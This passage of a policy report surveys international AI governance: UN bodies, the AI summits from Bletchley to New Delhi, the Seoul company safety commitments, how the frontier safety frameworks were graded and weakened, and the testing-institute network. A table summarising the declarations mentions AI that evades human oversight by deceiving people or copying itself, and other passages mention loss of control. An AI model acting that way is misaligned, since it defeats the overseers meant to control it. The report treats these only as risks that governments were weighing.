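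It is unclear who chose the members of the AI for Good Global Commission. The Commission's *Strategic Overview* names its leaders and makes the ITU its secretariat, but does not explain how anyone was selected, say to whom the Commission answers, or mention a vote by the ITU's member states. The ITU's leadership and the two co-chairs probably chose the members together. The Commission is most clearly accountable through Bogdan-Martin, whom the ITU's member states elect. They gave her a second term in 2026, and the ITU's rules do not allow a third.

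More than 30 civil society organisations objected within days. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) complained that civil society and academics were largely missing, and asked how the AI for Good Global Commission's role differed from those of the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel. An earlier version of the Commission's website listed civil society among the groups the Commission brings together. The later version leaves it out but promises new commissioners and a wider range of views.

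The ITU modelled the Commission on the Broadband Commission, which it founded with UNESCO in 2010 and which Kagame also co-chaired. That body made more than 70 policy recommendations and helped start a project to connect schools to the internet. It also missed several of its targets, including getting everyone online, as Munga (2026) notes in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*. Munga still sees an opening for African governments, which have more policymakers on the new Commission than those of any other region. Munga also hopes that the Commission's companies will help pay for infrastructure, though none has to contribute in return for its seat.

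### Coordination inside the UN

The ITU and UNESCO jointly lead the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which keeps track of the many UN bodies working on AI and includes more than 60 UN entities. In December 2025, as part of a 20-year review of the UN's work on the information society, the General Assembly gave the group the task of mapping the UN's capacity-building on AI, meaning its help with the skills and institutions that countries need. The group must also look for gaps in this work and report to the Global Dialogue.

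The group presented its first figures in Geneva on 7 July 2026, in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* session. It had counted 623 initiatives across 66 entities, and only 87, or 14%, involved more than one entity. UNESCO's representative called the work "system-wide but not yet systematized". She added that tools and research dominated, while training was comparatively scarce.

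A low rate of joint projects does not prove duplication, since the World Health Organization can train health officials without the ITU. National assessments are a clearer case of overlap. Besides UNESCO's readiness method, there is the UN Development Programme's (UNDP) AI Landscape Assessment. UNDP had completed 26 of these by July 2026 and had ten more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). The two tools are not identical, but a small ministry could reasonably ask why it should go through both.

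UNDP, the ITU and UNESCO have also built the UN AI Resource Hub, a public website unveiled in December 2025. It lists more than 1,000 AI projects from 55 entities, and since July 2026 it has also listed training courses and fellowships, with people to contact. An official in a small country can now look up what the UN offers without writing to dozens of agencies. The Hub can also show when two agencies are doing the same work, but the Working Group has no authority to make either stop.

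## Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Each AI summit produces a new declaration, whose subject depends largely on the host, whereas the OECD and UNESCO keep the same text for years. At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. In New Delhi in February 2026, about three times as many countries endorsed a declaration that covers spreading the benefits of AI and does not contain the word "risk".

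| Summit | Host's main theme | Endorsers | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil, Russia |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the closing day | United States, Britain |
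| New Delhi, February 2026 | Use of AI for development | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency by 24 February | South Africa, Nigeria |

Only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations have the support of both the United States and China.

### Bletchley Park: a warning about frontier AI

Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. It published five objectives two months beforehand, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Four concerned the risks of frontier AI and ways to make it safer, and the fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good.

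About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit, including ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists a varied group of governments, including the whole G7, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand added its name almost a year later.

The governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit, so diplomats must have settled most of the wording before the ministers arrived. The declaration's central claim is that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies based on them. They accepted that these policies would differ between countries, and they did not promise to restrict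 any model.

The declaration also covered bias, privacy and the gap between rich and poor countries, so later hosts who put development first were expanding on a theme it already included.

Participants discussed much stronger measures than the governments endorsed, and Britain recorded these proposals in its summary as chair. Some suggested that governments should presume certain models dangerous until proven safe. Others wanted governments to test models during training, or to turn voluntary commitments into law. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

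### Seoul: three goals and two groups of signatories

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. The South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values to guide AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper considered agreement on the two new values, innovation and inclusiveness, the summit's biggest achievement in *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*.

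Leaders met online for the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person the next day, China Daily reported. Each group agreed on its own text, and both texts are in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration and an annex on cooperation between the public institutes that test AI models. The ten were the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

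The ministers' statement added Mexico and New Zealand to the Bletchley signatories but lost Brazil, Ireland and China. China's absence mattered most because its companies are the main rivals to the American ones that lead the field. China's reasons for not signing are unclear. Dislike of the leaders' promise to protect "democratic values" may not explain the decision, since China had accepted that phrase in the G20's AI principles and the ministers did not use it.

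### Paris: the United States and Britain refuse

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. France wanted to advance AI in the public interest and to narrow the gap between countries that have access to the technology and those that do not. Participants came from more than 100 countries.

The main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its six priorities included wider access to AI, less market concentration, better jobs and environmental sustainability. As at earlier summits, the statement applied only to civil uses of AI, according to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025).

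Much of the work for the summit was done well in advance. Its working group on governance met for seven months and brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired the group. The EU's member governments approved the summit statement on 6 February, four days before the opening, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The Trump administration had then been in office for less than three weeks.

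The closing-day list of signatories on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action gave a later figure of 61 countries, plus the same two organisations. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

A British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the declaration. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

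The evidence on Britain's motives is mixed. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *For People, Planet, and Progress* that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the summit. This suggests a real interest in security. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention national security and contains even less about global governance. This time the United States endorsed the text too.

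The United States gave no formal reasons for refusing, according to the Law Gazette. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

This was an odd objection to the Paris statement, which contained little about safety and no new regulation. However, its signatories committed to the UN's planned Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel, and stressed the environment, gender equality and help for poorer countries. Judging by what American officials said a year later, the administration probably liked these parts least.

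### New Delhi: seven pillars and many voluntary initiatives

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and wanted to move the discussion from how companies build frontier models to how people use AI, especially in developing countries. Singh and colleagues at the think tank Carnegie India put attendance at about 600,000, while *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, reports more than 300,000 registered delegates. The lower figure is still 2,000 times the number at Bletchley.

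More than 20 heads of state or government attended the summit, but hardly anyone came from China. Perrigo (2026) noted in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the summit fell in the same week as Chinese New Year. China still endorsed the declaration.

The full text is in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). It has seven pillars:

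- access to AI resources such as digital infrastructure
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI in science
- access for social empowerment
- skills and training
- resilience, innovation and energy efficiency

Under each pillar, the governments point to something countries can use if they wish, such as a platform for sharing successful AI projects or a set of principles for retraining workers. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. In most cases the governments only "take note of" an initiative, the phrase the G20 used to avoid endorsing the OECD's recommendations to governments. All the signatories took note of a charter on spreading access to AI, but only 25 countries and organisations endorsed it, according to Singh and colleagues.

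Some of the wording became weaker during the negotiations. DGA Group reports that a proposed AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, became the Trusted AI Commons. "Inclusivity", a main theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, was left out of the final text. DGA Group suspects outside pressure but does not name a government. The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some initiatives that it thought duplicated UN work.

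The New Delhi declaration also omits the phrase "human rights", which appears in all three earlier declarations. This may have made the text easier to accept for some of the new signatories, which included Cuba, Iran and Myanmar.

### How many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration?

India released the declaration a day late to get more signatures. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said it already had more than 70 and that he hoped to pass 80, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*.

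When the text came out on 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. India's state broadcaster gave the total as "88 countries and international organisations" in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Some outlets then shortened this to 88 countries. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) has "88 Countries" in its headline, although a caption on the same page gives Vaishnaw's correct breakdown.

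Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The best count is therefore 89 countries, plus the EU and IFAD. The Belgrade embassy lists only 87 countries because its version includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

Singh and colleagues, writing in April, count 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD in one essay, but just over 92 countries and organisations combined in another. Another government may have joined after February. However, Singh and colleagues' figures need some care, because they also count nine countries for the Seoul Declaration and then name ten.

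South Africa and Nigeria had endorsed the Paris statement but were not among the 89. Neither was Pakistan, India's neighbour and rival. Their absence does not necessarily mean that they refused to endorse the declaration.

### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. The day before India published the declaration, he told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that governance must be local and that "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for bureaucratic control.

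Kratsios welcomed the summits' shift in theme from safety to action and then to impact, but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic. He cited the UN's Global Dialogue, which had not yet met, as an example of a forum that maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

Signing the declaration was consistent with this speech, because the declaration contains no rules and creates no body with authority over governments. The signatories promised to respect national sovereignty and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Unlike the Paris statement, the text does not mention the UN's work on AI. As MeriTalk observed, the emphasis on voluntary measures and innovation matches the Trump administration's positions.

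Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests, more hopefully, that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That is possible, but one signature on such an undemanding text is weak evidence.

The United States also had commercial reasons to accept the host's declaration, and refusing it would have soured the visit for no practical benefit. Kratsios urged countries to build their AI systems on American chips and models, and announced new finance and a corps of technical volunteers to help them. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains.

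Kratsios advised other countries not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic". A critic could fairly call the New Delhi declaration that.

### How severe risk faded from the texts

The main reason for holding the first summit was severe risk from frontier AI, meaning harm on a very large scale, for example if a model helped terrorists make a biological weapon or escaped human control. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The declarations' wording is more informative than these counts, which are crude and include the name of the Bletchley summit as one of the six Paris references.

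| Text | What it contains on severe risk from frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | A long paragraph on misuse and loss of control, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and an agenda for dealing with frontier risk |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | The "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, but no specific dangers |
| Seoul ministers' statement | Help for non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself |
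| Paris statement | Praise for the earlier summits' work on safety; the only risks named are those to "information integrity" |
| New Delhi declaration | A remark that it remains important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" |

The decline was uneven, as the Seoul ministers were more precise than the governments at Bletchley. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, no account of what became of the proposals, and none of the stronger ideas that participants at Bletchley had agreed to revisit in France, such as proof of safety before release.

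The sharpest break came in Paris, in a text that France and India had prepared and the United States then rejected, so American pressure is unlikely to explain its wording. That pressure may have contributed to the wording in New Delhi, but India also had its own priorities. Singh and colleagues note that India did not push to include safety in its declaration, although one of the summit's working groups had proposed the AI Safety Commons.

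There is little sign that people at the summits had stopped worrying. Perrigo reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New Delhi summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report there. According to DGA Group, side events covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at length, but political and industry leaders largely avoided these subjects in public discussions.

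### Has the series lost its purpose?

Many people who care about severe risk think the summits have moved away from their original purpose. Perrigo, a journalist at TIME, writes that the series was meant to help governments coordinate against threats from advanced AI, but that the New Delhi summit was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for India as a forum for that work. Brookings, which took part, also found it closer to a trade show than a policy conference. India's government said it expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years, which was far more specific than anything in the declaration.

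Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said people had discussed dangers such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports Brakel as saying that the official outcome reflected none of these discussions. DGA Group expects safety specialists to shift much of their effort to other conferences, including some that Chinese officials and companies attend.

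India's defenders reply that a global summit needs an agenda that interests the whole world. Most countries do not build frontier models, and Brookings notes that many of them fear missing out on AI because of cost, regulation or systems that do not suit their needs. Singh and colleagues argue that bringing AI to more people is a legitimate aim for international cooperation, and that governments need not settle safety first. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have used India's slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and she liked that India had.

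This is a good argument for adding subjects, but it does not explain why the hosts removed severe risk. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the warning at Bletchley. At Seoul, the same four countries signed a ministers' statement that covered weapons and loss of control in detail and also had whole sections on innovation and inclusivity. France and India could have kept a paragraph on severe risk and still talked mainly about development. By 2026, though, the United States might have refused to sign India's declaration if it had included such a paragraph.

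Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is more pessimistic about what any of these texts could achieve. He told Perrigo that frontier development takes place almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so most other governments have no leverage over it. If he is right, the missing paragraph matters less than the critics think, because 89 signatures would not have changed what a few companies do.

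The Bletchley declaration restrained nobody, but its agreed description of the dangers of AI probably made two other steps easier to justify. Britain used the summit to launch the International AI Safety Report, and several governments set up institutes to test models.

### How the next host is chosen

The series has no formal procedure for choosing a host. In practice, a government volunteers, prepares its bid with the current host and announces the result at the summit. Governments sometimes commit to hosting well ahead. Britain named the next two hosts, South Korea and France, in its summary of the Bletchley summit.

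At the Paris summit, Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, expressed Switzerland's interest in hosting a future summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). The government made its intention official in June 2025 and prepared the event in close contact with India. By January 2026 it had secured the money but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi on 19 February that Geneva would host the 2027 summit. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

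This system favours governments that can afford a summit and want the attention. It probably also gives the current host some say in who hosts next.

Most of the continuity between summits comes from overlapping hosts. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit after running its own, and India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before hosting the one in New Delhi. Switzerland plans to work with the United Arab Emirates in the same way.

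The declarations have provided less continuity between summits than the International AI Safety Report, which has kept the same chair under four different hosts. In Paris, governments praised the two previous summits and noted the voluntary commitments from them, but the New Delhi declaration does not mention any earlier summit.

### Geneva in 2027

The fifth summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Switzerland has two priorities: AI that brings prosperity to everyone, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The host has brought safety back into its plans but has not said whether this includes severe risk from frontier AI. In 2025 the government also hoped to highlight international law and fundamental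 rights, but neither is among the priorities it published in August 2026.

Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the 2027 Geneva summit as the Swiss government's delegate. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The promise about sponsors is useful after complaints that the last summit resembled a trade fair. Companies, researchers and civil society groups can join consultations beforehand.

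It is not yet clear whether Switzerland will seek a declaration. In August its government said it wanted partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that would last beyond the summit, but did not mention a text for governments to sign. The summit will take place 16 months after New Delhi, compared with less than seven months between Bletchley and Seoul.

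## The Seoul summit's company commitments and network of testing institutes

The Seoul summit of May 2024 led to two practical projects besides its two declarations. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models, and the governments at the leaders' session agreed that their AI testing institutes would work together. Both projects have continued since the summit, though several companies have weakened their promises and the institutes' network has dropped "safety" from its name.

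### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not name its drafters. Much of the substance probably came from the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies of the same kind. METR had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

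Each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit in February 2025

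The companies' strictest promise, meant for extreme cases, was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training to create a known threat. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", the policy also requires safeguards during development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

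The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but they could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive information. They could change their approach as the science developed, as long as they explained their reasons publicly.

The first 16 signatories included the main American developers, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). Four more companies joined later: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, had not signed by June 2026.

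### Who published a framework

The deadline was 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. The table uses the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers all 20 signatories.

| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A detailed policy before the Seoul commitments | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| A framework between the Seoul summit and March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
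| A draft in February 2025 and a final version later that year | xAI |
| A document that was not a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework on METR's list | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The deadline seems to have made a difference. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted four companies with a framework. By the following March there were 12, including xAI's draft. Some companies might have published one anyway, but probably not so many within a few months of each other.

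Some companies published something but still did not keep the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories just after the deadline and found that ten, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of their commitments. Six of the ten got an F. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and the group thought the risk thresholds were vague even at the companies that had done the most. ITU used the group's tracker in its 2025 governance report and counted six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short.

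xAI then set itself a new deadline of 10 May 2025 for a final framework and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. It had published one by December.

As of November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published the safety frameworks they promised, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Z.ai and Mistral still had no public framework in June 2026. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may have a framework from Mistral that the public cannot see.

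Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration assesses which companies kept their commitments. Watchdogs and researchers have checked this instead, without a mandate from the governments that announced the commitments.

### How good are the frameworks?

The most detailed grading comes from the group SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken mostly from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores so that others can check them.

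Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting practices that others already use.

Aviation is a demanding comparison for such a young field, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. They graded the companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires.

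Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This weakness is hard to excuse because the Seoul commitments say that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that outsiders could measure. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

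METR compared the same 12 companies' policies in December 2025 but did not grade them. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had a published policy that covered both parts of the strictest Seoul promise.

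### Companies weaken their promises

Four of those six companies have loosened or dropped pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous, either by then or since, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the reviewers could draw on the companies' published documents, and five of the companies also answered a questionnaire.

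The four companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic had committed to pause on its own, but in February 2026 it changed this to a commitment to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to what rivals do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

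The Seoul commitments contain no exception for competition. They let companies change how they meet the commitments, but it is a stretch to read this as permission to make the most important one conditional. There is a case for considering competitors, because a company that stopped alone might lose its lead to a less careful rival without making the world safer. However, if several companies made the same exception, they could weaken standards together, since each could cite the others' exceptions as justification.

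A company that weakened its written pledge might still pause, and some of the revisions made the frameworks stronger. Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the risks of using models inside the company. Meta added provisions on loss of control, and Anthropic committed to outside reviews of its risk reports.

Companies change their policies so often that they are hard to follow. Anthropic issued two new versions of its policy in 2025 and four in the first five months of 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The Seoul commitments require companies to give public reasons for such changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification.

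### Google and the four tests of accountability

On paper, Google did better than most signatories. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a framework in May 2024, well before the deadline. Problems began when Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

Google made the model available to everyone on 25 March 2025 without any information about safety testing and without a model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested. Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

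The commitments provide a partly clear standard for judging Google. Anyone could check whether it had published a framework by February 2025, but the commitments set no deadline for safety information about a new model and do not define deployment. Google could therefore argue that an experimental release did not count, though most people would say that a company has deployed a model once anyone can use it.

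Google met the reporting commitment, but late. It published its framework and eventually reported on the model. It has also answered the Hiroshima reporting framework's questionnaire.

No official body was responsible for questioning Google about the commitments, so journalists and politicians did it. In April, Fortune (2025) asked whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model and did not get an answer. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). After more than four months and considerable public pressure, Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the institute had been among the model's testers.

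The commitments provide no penalty for companies that break them. Google got some bad publicity but remained a signatory. Lawmakers asked for a definition of deployment, a fixed timetable for safety reports and the names of outside testers, but they could not require any of these.

Companies other than Google also published little or late. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, and in practice each company decides which of its models qualify.

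### When a framework becomes a legal duty

Two jurisdictions have since put frameworks of this kind into their rules. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A company that breaches its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, companies can follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

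The fourth test now has an answer for companies that California's law covers. But because they can be fined for breaking their own promises, the law could also lead them to promise less or write in vaguer terms. To limit this, the law lists subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

The Seoul summit's influence on these laws is hard to judge. Companies wrote the first frameworks before the summit, and legislators could have copied those. But by the time California acted, frameworks were normal among large developers, which made it harder to argue that requiring them was impractical.

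### The network of testing institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies how to test them better. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its founding meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. ISED Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was not part of the leaders' agreement at Seoul, while Germany and Italy, which were, are represented in the network only through the EU. China and India are not members.

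The network's members are quite different. The EU's AI Office is also a regulator, while most of the others only do research and testing. France joined before it had an institute and created one in January 2025. Canada gave its institute CA$50 million over five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Each government sets its institute's tasks and budget, and the network cannot overrule it.

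Members carried out three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. They began with a trial run, then tested models in about ten languages, and finally tested AI agents. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. Many of the lessons were about testing methods. Apparently minor choices, such as a model's settings or who scores the answers, can change the results. Unless institutes make these choices the same way, they cannot tell whether two models differ in safety or were tested differently.

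### "Safety" disappears from the names

Britain was the first to rename its institute, changing "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The United States followed in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests models for national security risks, but it must now also protect American companies from foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome, an unusual task for a member of an international safety network.

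The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain coordinates it. The new name reflects the group's focus on measuring and evaluating models, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the change as part of a wider trend.

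The new names do not prove that the institutes give less priority to severe risks, and Britain's narrower remit still covers the most dangerous ones. The network's new name may have helped keep the United States in it. An administration that dismisses talk of AI safety and rejects global governance can still support better measurement, which its own companies also need.

All ten founding members were still in the network when it met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. The network also completed its first best-practice guidance for outside organisations that evaluate models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose suitable tests, make results comparable, and bring out a model's full abilities so that a test does not underestimate them. The members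 plan to work next on best practice for AI agents.

This technical work is useful and few other bodies could do it, but it is modest compared with what governments discussed at Bletchley. The guidance helps evaluators measure what a model can do, but does not specify which results should stop a company from releasing it.

### Are these the summits' most useful results?

Supporters of the summits can point out that the company commitments and the network of testing institutes did more than any of the declarations. Nine more companies published plans for managing severe risks within ten months of the Seoul summit, and experts from ten public bodies now compare testing methods. Neither project needed a treaty or a new international organisation.

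The commitments probably had the most effect on companies that were not already leading on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had policies before Seoul and would presumably have kept working on them anyway. Without the summit, Amazon or Cohere might have waited much longer to write theirs. But a company could write very little and still be listed as having a framework, as Cohere's 8% score shows.

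The main objection to both projects is that they depend on people who can change their minds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. This is a fair description of the pledges to pause, but it is less true of the duty to publish a framework, which California can now enforce even if a company no longer wants to keep its Seoul promise.

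The institutes are more vulnerable because a government can cut its institute's budget or change its purpose, as Britain and the United States have shown, and the network has no independent power to prevent this. Many institutes also need companies to give them access to models before release. Four leading developers agreed to do so at Bletchley, but by late April 2024 three had yet to give the British institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

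Access can also come too late to be of much use. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished work on a model only after the company's own staff had been using it widely for some time. If the main danger is that a powerful model escapes control or that someone steals it, some of the risk arises before public release.

The two projects also leave a gap. The institutes are learning to measure dangerous abilities, and the companies have promised to act when a model reaches a threshold, but each company sets its own threshold.

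## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD's company reports

No official body asks companies what they have done about the Seoul commitments. The G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI covers many of the same topics, and the G7 asked the OECD, which has the staff to run a reporting system, to collect companies' reports on how they apply the code. G7 leaders can attract publicity and chief executives to the effort.

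### The code of 2023

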